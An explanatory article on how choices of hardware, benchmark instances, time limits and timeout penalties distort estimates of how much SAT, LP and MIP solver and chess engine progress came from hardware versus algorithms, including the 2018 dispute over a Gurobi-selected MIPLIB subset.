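# Measurement pitfalls in splitting solver and chess engine progress between hardware and software

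## What does it mean to split progress between hardware and software?

A solver is a program that works out the answer to a precisely stated problem in logic or mathematics. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists manufacturing, transport, energy, finance and staff scheduling among the fields that use such programs. A chess engine takes a chess position and returns a move. Both kinds of program perform far better today than they did in the 1990s. Part of the improvement comes from hardware, since the same program runs faster on a faster computer. The rest comes from software, because programmers have found better algorithms, or step-by-step methods for reaching the answer.

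Several research groups have tried to measure how much hardware and software each contributed, and people outside the field rely on the results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites studies of solvers as evidence that algorithms have mattered about as much as faster hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) asked for similar measurements in chess because he wanted to forecast how quickly AI software would improve if research on it grew massively. But a figure such as "50 times faster" depends heavily on which programs the researchers ran, on which problems, on which computer and for how long.

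### What the programs produce and how researchers score them

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either outputs an assignment that makes the whole formula true or reports that none exists. For example, the formula "A or B, and not A" has a solution, with A false and B true. Adding "and not B" leaves it with no solution. Industrial formulas are vastly longer, but the output has the same form.

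A linear programming (LP) solver maximizes or minimizes a linear objective, such as total profit or cost, under linear constraints. It outputs the best value and the variable values that achieve it. If a workshop has seven hours of labour, each table takes two hours, and the goal is to make as many tables as possible, the LP answer is 3.5 tables. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver handles the same sort of problem when some variables must be whole numbers. If the number of tables must be whole, the MIP answer is three.

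The whole-number requirement makes the problem much harder. Most MIP solvers first solve the LP version, then pick a variable that came out fractional and split the problem in two. In the workshop, one branch would allow at most three tables and the other would require at least four. The solver repeats this on each branch and drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number answer found so far. Programmers call these subproblems nodes, and a difficult problem can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

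An instance is one specific problem given to a solver, such as a staff schedule or a logic formula. A benchmark set is a fixed list of instances that researchers use to compare solvers. The standard source for MIP is MIPLIB, a public library that academics and solver companies have updated several times since the early 1990s.

Two correct solvers will report the same best value for an instance, or the same verdict on a formula, so researchers compare their running times instead of their answers. The speedup factor is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same instance. If the running time falls from 600 seconds to 20 seconds, the speedup factor is 30.

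Chess engines can't be compared by finishing time, because none can calculate perfect play from the opening position. Testers instead limit the thinking time and compare how well the engines play. They have the engines play each other many times and convert the share of points into an Elo difference, a rating gap between two players. Even a long match can't measure that gap if one engine wins every game. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), by a forum author writing as hippke, describes an overnight match in which the modern engine Stockfish won all 1,000 games against the old engine Rebel 6.0. The result showed that Stockfish was stronger, but not by how much.

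A tester can get something closer to a speedup factor by giving the weaker engine more computation until the match is even. When hippke did this with two versions of Stockfish, the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the 2021 version. Hippke ran these matches only at fast time controls, with 30 seconds or less per game.

### Four combinations of program and computer

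To separate hardware from software, a researcher needs an old program, a new program, an old computer and a new computer. Running each program on each computer gives a two-by-two table of running times for an instance.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | a | b |
| **New program** | c | d |

The total speedup over the period is a/d. There are two routes from a to d:

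- Replace the computer first and then the program: a/d = (a/b) × (b/d).
- Replace the program first and then the computer: a/d = (a/c) × (c/d).

Both equations are true whatever the four times are. They split the credit between hardware and software in the same way only if the new program has the same advantage on both computers, so that a/c = b/d. Then a/b = c/d as well, and one hardware factor and one algorithm factor describe the whole table.

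Suppose the old program takes a = 1,000 seconds on the old computer and b = 100 seconds on the new one, while the new program takes c = 50 seconds on the old computer and d = 5 seconds on the new one. The new computer is ten times faster with either program, and the new program is 20 times faster on either computer. The total speedup is 10 × 20 = 200, whichever is replaced first.

Now suppose the new program keeps more data in memory than the old computer can hold without slowing down. Its time on the old computer rises from 50 seconds to 200, and the other three times stay the same.

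| | Old computer | New computer | Hardware factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 |
| **New program** | 200 s | 5 s | 40 |
| **Algorithm factor** | 5 | 20 | |

The total speedup is still 200. A researcher who replaces the computer first will credit hardware with a factor of 10 and algorithms with a factor of 20, while one who replaces the program first will credit hardware with 40 and algorithms with 5. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors become shares that add up to 100%, hardware's share is 43% in the first case and 70% in the second.

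Neither researcher has made a mistake. A factor of four appears only when the new program runs on the new computer, and the table gives no basis for crediting it to one rather than the other. This factor is also easy to miss. Someone who multiplies the hardware factor measured with the old program (10) by the algorithm factor measured on the old computer (5) will report a total of 50, when the true total is 200.

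### Who has filled the cells

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations of old and new SAT solvers with old and new computers. Three solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a Xeon machine from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances, and its score was the number it solved.

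They compared old solvers on the new computer with new solvers on the old computer. The new solvers solved more instances on average, about 94 against 80. They also compared the groups by virtual best solver, a hypothetical solver that matches the fastest time any solver in the group achieved on each instance. Both virtual best solvers solved 124 instances. They concluded that algorithms had a slight advantage. However, the programs did not benefit equally from better hardware. The new computer increased the number of instances solved by the old solver siege from 37 to 93, but the number solved by the even older Grasp rose only from 73 to 76.

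Most comparisons test only some combinations of hardware and software. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) covers a test of 15 SAT solvers from the 2016 to 2020 competitions, all run on the same hardware and the same 400 instances. This is a sound way to exclude the effect of faster computers, but it measures the algorithmic gain on one modern machine, which may differ from the gain on an older one.

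In chess, hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and still at about 3,000 with the computation of a 1997 PC. Christiano proposed a test at each end of the period. The first measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat the old one on the old engine's hardware, and the second measures how much the old engine needs to keep up on the new engine's hardware. The two results can differ because programmers write each engine for the computers of its day. Christiano therefore counted three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third corresponds to the unassigned factor of four in the invented table.

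Cell c, the new program on the old computer, is usually the hardest to fill, because old computers break or end up in museums and new programs often fail to start on them. Some years before the SAT contest, Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016) wrote in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming* that they knew of no experiment in which anyone had deliberately run a new algorithm on a much older machine.

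### The study of LP and MIP solvers from 2001 to 2020

The best-known recent attempt to split LP and MIP progress between hardware and software is an article by Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold, Jaap Pedersen and Charlie Vanaret. According to the Zuse Institute Berlin, it is the most cited article in its journal since 2022. Researchers still cite it for the size of solver speedups, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) does. It is also a good test case for measurement problems because Koch and his coauthors are unusually open about what their numbers leave out.

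*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares two virtual best solvers. The old one combines the commercial programs CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and, for LP only, Mosek 3 (2003). The new one combines the 2019 and 2020 releases of CPLEX, Xpress and Gurobi, and adds Mosek and a newer program, COPT, for LP. All programs ran with default settings.

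Koch and colleagues used a virtual best solver because they wanted to measure the progress of the field, not of one company, and they argued that a user with a hard instance would pick the best program available. When the MIPLIB developers tested the three leading commercial programs around 2010, all three had roughly the same average time over the benchmark set, but on single instances the fastest could beat the slowest by a factor of 1,000. For example, if solver A takes 10 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, and solver B has the same times in reverse, their averages are identical. The virtual best solver, which uses the faster program on each instance, takes 10 seconds on both. In practice the user does not know beforehand which program will be fastest, so a virtual best solver is somewhat better than any program a person could buy.

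Their headline figures are as follows.

| | Algorithm factor | Hardware factor | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LP** | about 9 | about 20 | about 180 |
| **MIP** | about 50 | about 20 | about 1,000 |

Algorithms alone made MIP solvers 50 times faster over 20 years, or roughly 22% a year. With faster hardware included, a MIP instance that took fifteen minutes in 2001 would take under a second in 2020. Much of the algorithmic gain comes from searching fewer nodes. On the instance bell5, the old solver searched 687,056 nodes and the new one searched 915.

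The algorithm factors come from running both groups of solvers on the same modern PC, an eight-core Intel i7-9700K, and cover only instances that both groups solved within 24 hours. That includes 56 of the 60 LP instances but only 105 of the 339 MIP instances. The factor of 50 for MIP excludes the other 234 instances (69%), mostly because the old solvers ran out of time on them. Koch and colleagues say their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress for this reason.

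### How the study measured hardware

The factor of 20 for hardware is based on two small experiments that compared the modern PC with an 870 MHz Pentium III. Both were meant to keep the program fixed and change only the machine.

Koch and colleagues ran the barrier algorithm in CPLEX 7 on 33 linear programs (LPs). A barrier algorithm moves through the interior of the set of allowed solutions, while the older simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. The modern PC was 21 times faster on average, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times across instances.

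The other experiment used network simplex, a special form of the simplex method for problems about moving goods through a network at the lowest cost. The authors chose it because the code seems not to have changed in two decades. CPLEX 7.0 and CPLEX 12.10 took exactly the same number of steps on all 16 instances and were equally fast on the same machine. Any difference between the Pentium III and the modern PC should therefore come from the machine. The individual times in Koch and colleagues' slides on the study average 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 56 seconds on the modern PC, a factor of about 21.

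That result is for a PC running nothing else. When a memory-heavy task kept the other cores busy, the average time rose to 121 seconds and the hardware factor dropped to about 9.5. On three large road networks in Texas, the factor dropped to 7. The speed of the network simplex method depends strongly on how fast the machine can fetch data from memory, and busy cores compete for that access.

Across both experiments, the hardware factor ranged from about 7 to about 47. If either extreme applied to MIP solving as a whole, the total speedup would be 350 or 2,350 instead of 1,000. Twenty is a reasonable middle value for a lightly loaded PC, but it is an average over particular programs and workloads. It is also much higher than clock speed alone would suggest, since even at its top speed of 4.7 GHz, the modern chip's clock is only about five times as fast as the Pentium III's. The rest of the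 gain presumably comes from better memory and chips that do more work per cycle.

The totals of 180 and 1,000 are products of separately measured factors. In the four-cell table, the hardware experiments compare a with b and the solver experiments compare b with d. Multiplying the two ratios would give the exact total if they came from the same instances and programs, but they do not. The hardware experiments covered only LP and network problems, with no search through a tree of nodes, so the MIP total depends on the assumption that old MIP codes gained about as much from the new machine. Cell c is empty because the new 64-bit programs do not run on the old 32-bit computer.

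Under this route, whatever the new solvers gained from extra cores also counts as algorithmic progress, although that gain would not exist without the hardware. The new solvers were run with one thread and with eight, which means on one core or on up to eight at once, and the better time was kept. The old MIP codes could use only one core.

Koch and colleagues timed the full change from a to d on nine selected instances, running the old code on the Pentium III and the new code on the modern PC. The speedup factors ranged from 33 to 43,725. Nine hand-picked instances can't confirm an average of 1,000, but the wide range shows that an average is a poor guide to the speedup on any one problem.

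Multiplying factors in this way is common in the field and can produce very large totals. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, repeats an estimate that MIP software became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. With hardware gains included, it gives a total speedup of around 450 billion, which implies a hardware factor of about 577,000. Nobody could have timed such a speedup directly, because a task that takes one second on the new system would have needed about 14,000 years on the old one.

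### Choices that could move the figures

In their slides, Koch and colleagues list the choices that anyone making such a comparison has to make, including the machine, the solvers, the instances, the time limit, the treatment of runs that hit the limit, the amount of memory, the number of cores and the parameter settings. Even the choice of machine soon needs revisiting. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MIP solver that used graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many similar calculations at once. By July 2026, *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) had reported tests of a modified version of Gurobi that ran an LP method on a GPU.

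After the runs finish, researchers must also decide how to average speedup factors that differ by a thousand or more, whether to report hard instances separately, and how much of a difference to attribute to chance. They must also consider whether developers tuned the new programs on the benchmark instances. Chess testers must choose the thinking time, the opponents, the opening positions and the scale that converts game results into ratings.

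## How does the choice of test problems change the answer?

A speedup factor applies to one instance. To describe a solver, researchers average the factors over a benchmark set, so the result depends on which instances the set includes. Six invented instances show how much this choice can matter. The times assume that neither program has a time limit.

| Instance | Old solver | New solver | Speedup factor |
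|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 s | 1 s | 1 |
| **B** | 40 s | 10 s | 4 |
| **C** | 1,600 s | 100 s | 16 |
| **D** | 64,000 s | 1,000 s | 64 |
| **E** | 2,560,000 s | 10,000 s | 256 |
| **F** | 25,000 s | 100,000 s | 1/4 |

The new solver is slower on F, as sometimes happens with real programs. A common way to average the six speedup factors is to multiply them and take the sixth root, which gives 8. If the researcher stops every run after 24 hours (86,400 seconds), the old solver no longer finishes E, and the new one no longer finishes F.

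| Instances kept | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| All six, with unlimited time | 8 |
| All but A (too easy) | 12 |
| All but F (new solver fails) | 16 |
| All but E (old solver fails) | 4 |
| A to D (both solvers finish) | 8 |
| B to D (both finish, and not too easy) | 16 |

Leaving out the easy instance raises the average, because both programs finish it within a second and have little room to differ. Leaving out F also raises it, since F is the new solver's worst result. Leaving out E removes the new solver's best result and halves the average. Keeping only the instances that both programs finish happens to give the right answer here, because the effects of leaving out E and F cancel. A researcher with real data could not know that they cancel without running the old solver on E for a month.

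### Why MIPLIB needs new editions

Robert Bixby and two colleagues released the first MIPLIB in 1992, and further editions followed in 1996, 2003, 2010 and 2017. The 2017 edition counts as the sixth because there was another early revision. Berthold (2024) explains in *Reminder*, a message to a research mailing list, that new editions became necessary as more industries adopted MIP solvers and the instances grew larger.

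The number of instances solved also stops measuring progress once solvers can solve the whole benchmark set. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a history of the public solver comparisons run at Arizona State University, gives scores for the 87 instances in the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set. On a single thread, Gurobi solved 78 of them in November 2011 and CPLEX solved 73. By September 2017, both solved all 87.

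In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2019) measured how much faster solvers became on those 87 instances between the set's release in April 2011 and December 2018, using the same hardware throughout. The virtual best solver, which takes the fastest of the CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress times on each instance, became 2.70 times faster. The virtual worst solver, which takes the slowest, became 3.62 times faster. They put the improvement from algorithms alone at roughly 16% a year, and said this progress was why the old set no longer reflected the frontier of the field.

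When a test set is replaced by a new edition, the new solver times can't be compared directly with the old ones. In June 2018, Gurobi 8.0 averaged 60.9 seconds in Mittelmann's tests on 220 instances from MIPLIB 2010 that solvers were known to handle. In November 2018, on the same model of 12-core machine, Gurobi 8.1 averaged 207 seconds on the 240 benchmark instances of MIPLIB 2017. The average more than tripled because the new set was harder.

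The next edition, MIPLIB 2024, seems not to have appeared by late 2026. MIPLIB's submission page gave 30 November 2024 as the deadline for new instances, but Berthold announced an extension to 31 December. In March 2026, Mittelmann still expected publication "soon" (*Benchmarking Optimization Software*, 2026). MIPLIB's download page offered only the 2017 edition in April 2026. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) still drew its general test instances from that edition in November.

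The 2017 edition of MIPLIB is becoming easier for solvers, as its predecessor did. The change log lists a 2024 revision that updated the status of 30 instances, many of them to "easy", meaning that a solver can finish them within an hour.

### How the committee chose the 2017 set

Committee members picked the instances for earlier editions of MIPLIB by hand. For MIPLIB 2017, a committee of 21 people, including developers of nine solvers, used a largely automatic procedure. Gleixner and colleagues report how many instances remained after each step of the procedure.

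| Step | Instances left |
|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,721 |
| Remove trivial instances and those with no whole-number variables | 5,666 |
| Thin out large groups of similar models | 2,182 |
| Select the MIPLIB 2017 collection | 1,065 |
| Keep only instances suitable for benchmarking | 499 |
| Select the benchmark set | 240 |

The submissions consisted of 3,670 new instances and 2,051 from the pool gathered for the 2010 edition. Many were near-copies of one another. One group held 360 versions of a single production-planning problem, and keeping them all would have given a large advantage to a solver that happened to be good at that problem. The committee kept at most ten instances from any group at this stage and at most five in the collection.

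To choose among the rest, the committee described each instance by 110 features, such as its size and the types of constraint in it, and grouped the instances into clusters. It then formulated the selection as a MIP problem, with constraints that stopped any cluster from dominating, and used a solver to find good candidate sets. The committee wanted variety, and Gleixner and colleagues say they did not try to reproduce the mix of submitted problems, so an average over the set is not an average over the problems users solve.

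The committee also ran eight solvers on every submission with a limit of four hours, which took almost 40 years of processor time. No solver finished 1,969 of the 5,721 submissions (34%). To be suitable for the benchmark set, an instance had to meet two conditions on difficulty:

- At least one of the eight solvers finished it within four hours.
- At least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more.

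Further conditions mainly excluded instances on which rounding errors could lead solvers to different answers. Before any thinning, 1,958 instances failed the test because they were too hard and 741 because they were too easy.

The committee required that some solver could finish each instance because an instance that nobody solves cannot separate one solver from another. Four instances in MIPLIB 2003 were still unsolved 15 years after its release. But the requirement also biases measurements of progress. For progress up to 2017 it favours the new programs, because at least one 2017 solver is certain to solve each benchmark instance, while solvers from 2001 have no such guarantee. For progress after 2017 it hides part of the gain, because the set contains none of the instances that first became solvable in later years.

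The benchmark set can change slightly even within one edition of MIPLIB. In June 2019 the maintainers found that two benchmark instances were numerically unstable, and they replaced five instances in all to keep the set balanced, according to MIPLIB's news page. Results from before and after the change therefore come from slightly different sets.

### Which instances count towards the factor of 50

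The 24-hour limit in the study by Koch and colleagues excluded 149 of the 240 instances (62%) in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, because no old solver could solve them in that time. These instances don't count towards the factor of 50, although the new programs made the greatest practical difference on them.

The time limit also caps the speedup that can be measured on the remaining instances. An instance enters the average only if the old solvers took at most 86,400 seconds. If the new solvers need 100 seconds, the largest measurable speedup is 864. If they need an hour, it is 24. The study therefore cannot measure a very large speedup on any instance that is still hard today, even if the true factor is in the thousands. This bias, too, understates the progress due to algorithms.

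The study also has a bias in the other direction, because it would drop any instance that the old solvers finish and the new ones do not, like F in the invented table. Such instances are probably rare when the new side is a virtual best solver, because every program in it would have to fail on the same instance.

Counting solved instances to bring the 149 back in would be misleading, because the committee chose the 240 so that recent programs could solve them. The new programs would score close to 240 and the old ones 91, but the programs of 2017 failed on a third of the original 5,721 submissions. Giving unfinished runs a fair weight is a separate problem from choosing the set.

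Other exclusion rules push the figure up. When Gurobi (2021) compared versions 9.0, 9.1 and 9.5 of its solver on 745 models, it discarded 12 because of inconsistent answers and 282 because no version could solve them. It then measured the speedup on the 162 models in the bracket above 100 seconds, which make up 22% of the original set. These may be the most useful models for a customer whose own models are slow, but the measurement leaves out most models that finish quickly and all those that no version could solve.

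Excluding even a few instances can also bias the result. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* sampled 60 MIPLIB instances at random to test better settings for SCIP, an academic solver. It dropped one because SCIP, with its default settings, could not complete its preparatory simplification within 600 seconds. Dropping an instance on which the default settings fail can only hide a gain, though one in sixty will rarely matter much. Sometimes the measure makes exclusions necessary. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduces a benchmark of how quickly solvers find good solutions, and it uses 233 of the 240 instances because the other seven have no solution.

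### Models that reach a library and models that nobody writes

Committees choose test problems from submitted models, and people mostly submit models that gave them trouble. Gleixner and colleagues took many instances from NEOS, a free online service that solved more than a million MIP instances from 2014 to 2016. They sampled 710 from the 14,571 that had needed more than five minutes. Nearly 50 other submissions came from the user-support departments of two commercial solvers, where customers tend to send models that run badly.

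Suppose an old and a new solver are equally good. Each takes 10 seconds on half of all instances and 1,000 seconds on the other half, and an instance that is slow for one is no more likely to be slow for the other. Users of the old solver submit only the instances that took it 1,000 seconds. The new solver takes 10 seconds on half of these and 1,000 seconds on the rest, so the speedup factors are 100 and 1. Their geometric mean is 10, so the new solver appears ten times faster even though the two are equally good.

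The bias reverses if the submitters used the new solver. The NEOS instances were slow for people working in 2014 to 2016, so they may be slightly biased against the solvers of those years. Comparing 2001 solvers with 2016 solvers on such instances would understate progress, and comparing 2016 solvers with 2026 solvers would overstate it. The real effect is surely smaller than in the example, since an instance that is slow for one solver is usually slow for others.

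Old test collections understate solver progress because they lack models that nobody wrote, since they would have been too hard for the solvers of the time. For example, a planner in 2000 who knew that no solver could handle an hourly production schedule would have written a daily one. The daily model may have ended up in a library, where researchers can time both old and new solvers on it. They can't do the same with the hourly model, on which the new solver's advantage would be greatest, because it doesn't exist. Berthold's account of growing instances and new industries fits this explanation, but no benchmark can measure the size of the effect without these unwritten models.

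Modellers also adapt their formulations to the solver they have. A model from 2000 probably avoids whatever slowed down solvers at the time, which makes older programs look better, while a model from 2017 may depend on techniques that only newer programs have. A study that mixes instances from several editions, as Koch and colleagues did, at least avoids taking all its problems from one end of the period.

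### Why SAT Competition scores do not form a series

MIPLIB keeps the same benchmark set for years. The SAT Competition, a regular contest between SAT solvers, brings in new instances each time, partly so that entrants cannot tune their programs to instances they already know. Rules introduced in 2017 required each team to bring 20 new instances. At least ten had to be moderately difficult, meaning that MiniSat, an older solver, could not solve them within a minute but the team's own solver could within an hour.

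The lower limit on instance difficulty is fixed because MiniSat stays the same, but the upper limit rises because a team with a better solver can submit harder instances. If winners three years apart each solve 300 of 400 instances, the later one may still be much better, since the instances may have become harder at about the same rate as the solvers improved. The scores do work well for ranking entrants within a single year, which is their purpose.

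Multiplying each year's speedup over the previous winner does not fix the series either, because the test instances change from year to year. Suppose solver B is twice as fast as solver A on the first year's instances, and solver C is twice as fast as B on the second year's. Multiplying the two makes C four times as fast as A. But if C is only 1.2 times as fast as B on the first year's instances, it is only 2.4 times as fast as A on them, and A may never have run on the second year's instances.

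Running all the solvers again on one set of problems, as in the test that the AI Index reported, makes their scores comparable. But the result still depends on whether the set comes from the beginning or the end of the period.

### The 99 instances of 2018

The most public dispute over test problems began at the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, an operations research society, where the new MIPLIB edition was released. Gurobi had for years turned Mittelmann's tables into bar charts for its advertising. At the meeting, it announced that its solver was 2.69 times faster than IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than FICO's Xpress, and presented these figures as Mittelmann's results on MIPLIB 2017.

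The subset covered only 99 of the 240 benchmark instances. In Mittelmann's own results of 1 November for the full set, Gurobi led CPLEX by a factor of 1.48 and Xpress by 2.01 with 12 threads. With 48 threads, the factors were 1.35 and 1.90. Gurobi was still the fastest of the three, but the subset had made its lead over Xpress look almost three times as large.

The choice of instances may not explain the whole difference. FICO's *MIP Benchmarking*, which does not name the competitor, objects to the subset of instances, to the failure to say which ones were in it, and to the use of a PAR-10 score, which counts every unfinished run as ten times the time limit. The ratio of two PAR-10 scores depends partly on this penalty, so it is not a speedup factor.

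A rough calculation suggests how much the subset favored Gurobi. If all the figures were ordinary averages of speedup factors, then on the 141 omitted instances CPLEX would be about 3% faster than Gurobi, and Xpress about level with it. That could happen if most of the omitted instances were either very easy or unsolved by all three programs, but the PAR-10 penalty may equally have inflated the figures for the 99 instances in the subset.

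Gurobi apologised on the last day of the conference and retracted the claims in full on 7 November. In the retraction, which Mittelmann reproduces, Gurobi wrote that it had selected the subset itself and had thought the selection fair, "but now realize that it was not". Gurobi added that Mittelmann had only produced the log files from which it took its numbers. The retraction does not explain how Gurobi picked the 99 instances.

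Tobias Achterberg, Zonghao Gu and Michael Winkler of Gurobi then wrote a paper on good benchmarking practice, dated 13 December 2018, that used a failed evaluation as its main example. They said the evaluation looked reasonable at first glance but broke many of their guidelines on choosing test sets and comparing solvers, and so led to "completely wrong conclusions". Achterberg and Winkler had both served on the MIPLIB 2017 committee and knew how to choose a balanced test set, but Gurobi still published figures from an unbalanced one.

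IBM and FICO asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all his benchmarks, and he decided to remove Gurobi's too. This took IBM's CPLEX out of 15 of his 22 benchmarks and the other two solvers out of 13 each. FICO said publicly that such benchmarks had limited value for its customers. Gurobi's results later returned, but Mittelmann notes in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* that the company withdrew in August 2024. Gurobi said it did so because many of the test sets were too small by current standards and the organisers lacked the resources to check for over-tuning.

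The loss is considerable for anyone measuring progress. For most of a decade, independent tests had compared the three leading commercial programs side by side, with public instances and log files. A researcher who wants to continue that record now has to obtain all three programs and run them again.

### When the ranking holds but the factor does not

Some evidence suggests that the choice of instances matters less than these cases imply. The QBF Gallery compares solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, an extension of SAT in which a formula may have to hold for every value of some variables. Its organisers sampled seven benchmark sets and found that the solvers ranked in the same order on all seven. This is somewhat reassuring for a reader who only wants to know which solver is best.

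However, the experiment is a limited measure of progress, because its samples all share any bias in the pool they came from. If the pool contains only models that people found hard, so does every sample, and seven identical rankings show only that the result does not depend on which models were drawn from the pool. A ranking also leaves out how far apart the solvers are. If three solvers average 10, 20 and 40 seconds on one set and 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds on another, their order is the same, but the fastest is 4 times as fast as the slowest on the first set and 100 times as fast on the second.

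As a real example, the table shows Gurobi's lead over rival commercial MIP solvers on three sets of instances in 2018, all from Mittelmann's log files or tables.

| Instances | Lead over CPLEX | Lead over Xpress |
|---|---|---|
| 220 solvable instances from MIPLIB 2010 (12 threads) | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| 240 benchmark instances from MIPLIB 2017 (12 threads) | 1.48 | 2.01 |
| 99 instances chosen by Gurobi | 2.69 | 5.51 |

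Gurobi is first, CPLEX second and Xpress third in every row. The first two rows use the same versions of CPLEX and Xpress, and their Gurobi versions are one minor update apart. Yet Gurobi's lead over Xpress ranges from 1.56 to 5.51. A study that divides progress between hardware and software needs the size of the gap between old and new programs, which cannot be inferred from a stable ranking of solvers.

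## What should be done with runs that never finish?

Researchers can't let a solver run forever, so they stop any run that reaches a set time limit. The running time of such a run, called a timeout, is censored, meaning that researchers know only that the true time is longer than the limit. A solver that times out after an hour might have needed 61 minutes or a thousand years.

The term "censoring" comes from statistics, where it often describes medical studies that end before every patient has died. It is common in solver research too. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard collection of solver data in which some data sets have more than 70% of their running times censored. In a study of progress, most of the timeouts usually belong to the old solver, so how a researcher treats them affects the reported gain.

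### Three treatments of the same results

In this invented example, an old and a new solver run on five instances. The old solver times out on two of them.

| Instance | Old solver | New solver | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| **2** | 100 s | 20 s | 5 |
| **3** | 1,000 s | 50 s | 20 |
| **4** | timeout | 100 s | unknown |
| **5** | timeout | 200 s | unknown |

A researcher could drop instances 4 and 5, count the time limit as the old solver's time, or count a multiple of the limit. The usual way to apply a multiple is the PAR-k score (penalised average runtime), which counts each timeout as k times the limit, so PAR-1 counts the limit itself. A PAR-k score averages one solver's running times, but researchers can use the same penalty when they calculate speedup factors.

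| Treatment of the timeouts | Factor on instance 4 | Factor on instance 5 | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop both instances** | none | none | 5.8 |
| **Count a one-hour limit** | 36 | 18 | 10.5 |
| **Count a 24-hour limit** | 864 | 432 | 37.5 |
| **Count ten times a 24-hour limit (PAR-10)** | 8,640 | 4,320 | 94 |

The averages are again geometric means, the third or fifth root of the product. The highest average is 16 times the lowest, although every row compares the same two solvers.

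A simple rule explains the last three rows. If the old solver alone times out on a share c of the instances, multiplying the limit or the penalty k by m multiplies the reported average speedup by m^c. On each of those instances, the speedup factor is k times the limit divided by the new solver's time, so it is multiplied by m. With n instances in total, the product of all n factors is multiplied by m^(c × n), and taking the nth root leaves m^c.

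In the example, c is 2/5. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 multiplies the average by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, which takes it from 37.5 to 94. Raising the limit from one hour to 24 multiplies the average by 24^0.4, or about 3.6, which takes it from 10.5 to 37.5.

The rule is exact only if c stays fixed. A larger penalty never changes c, but a longer time limit may, by letting some of the old solver's runs finish. Instances on which both solvers time out always have a factor of 1, whatever the limit or penalty. If only the new solver times out on a share d of the instances, the exponent becomes c − d.

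### The effect on the MIP figures

Koch and colleagues left out every instance with a timeout when they calculated their factor of 50 for MIP. To measure how much the treatment of timeouts would have changed their result, they also included the timeouts on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set under different time limits and penalties.

| Time limit | PAR-1 | PAR-10 | PAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One hour** | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
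| **24 hours** | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The largest figure is 220 times the smallest.

Applying the rule in reverse to the factors in the table gives the share of timeouts. With a one-hour limit, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the factor by about 6.1, which is 10^0.78 or 10^0.79, so the old solvers but not the new ones must have timed out on about 78% of the instances. With a 24-hour limit, each tenfold increase multiplies the factor by 4.9, which implies about 69%. Koch and colleagues do not report these shares, which are calculated here from the published factors.

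The two rows of the table are also consistent with each other. As the limit rises from one hour to 24 hours, c falls from 78% to 69%, so the factor should grow by between 9 and 12, and it grows by 9.1.

The implied 69% is somewhat higher than the 62% of instances (149 of 240) that no old solver finished in a day. The comparison probably covered fewer than 240 instances, because Koch and colleagues left out a few that even the new solvers could not finish in six hours, and others that both sides solved too quickly to time reliably. But the exclusions they list would raise the share to 69% only if all of them came from the 2017 set. Several came from older editions, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

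One passage of their paper and a slide from a talk on the study give 156 instead of 149, almost certainly by mistake. Both put the share at 62%, which matches 149 of 240, whereas 156 would be 65%. The more detailed results also refer to 149 instances, of which all the new solvers finished 105 and the new virtual best solver finished 123 in under ten minutes.

Koch and colleagues reported the speedup factor of 50 separately from the 149 newly solvable instances. They argued that anyone who can choose both the instances and the time limit can produce any speedup factor by adding instances that the old solvers cannot finish and raising the time limit. Reporting the two figures separately avoids this problem. It also shows that much of the progress consists of solving instances that could not be solved before, which is not visible in an average speedup.

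The PAR-1 figure looks closest to the measured 50 partly by coincidence, because it depends on the time limit. It is 37 with a one-hour limit, but by the same rule it would reach 50 at a limit of about an hour and a half and keep rising with longer limits.

### Lower bounds and guesses

Dropping the timeouts usually understates progress, as it did in the MIP study. On the 149 instances, the new virtual best solver needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds, while the old one would have needed more than 86,400 seconds on each. The average speedup on these instances is therefore at least 830, far above 50. Koch and colleagues rightly warn against presenting 830 as an estimate of the speedup, but it is a valid lower bound.

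Counting the limit as the running time also gives a lower bound on the true speedup, as long as the new solver finishes, because the old solver's true time is longer than the limit. The factor of 335 therefore does not exaggerate the average speedup on the instances used to calculate it. Raising the limit could increase the figure forever only if the old solvers never finished, and then the true average would have no upper limit either. However, the figure depends on the time limit the researchers chose and on how many instances in the set were too hard for the old solvers.

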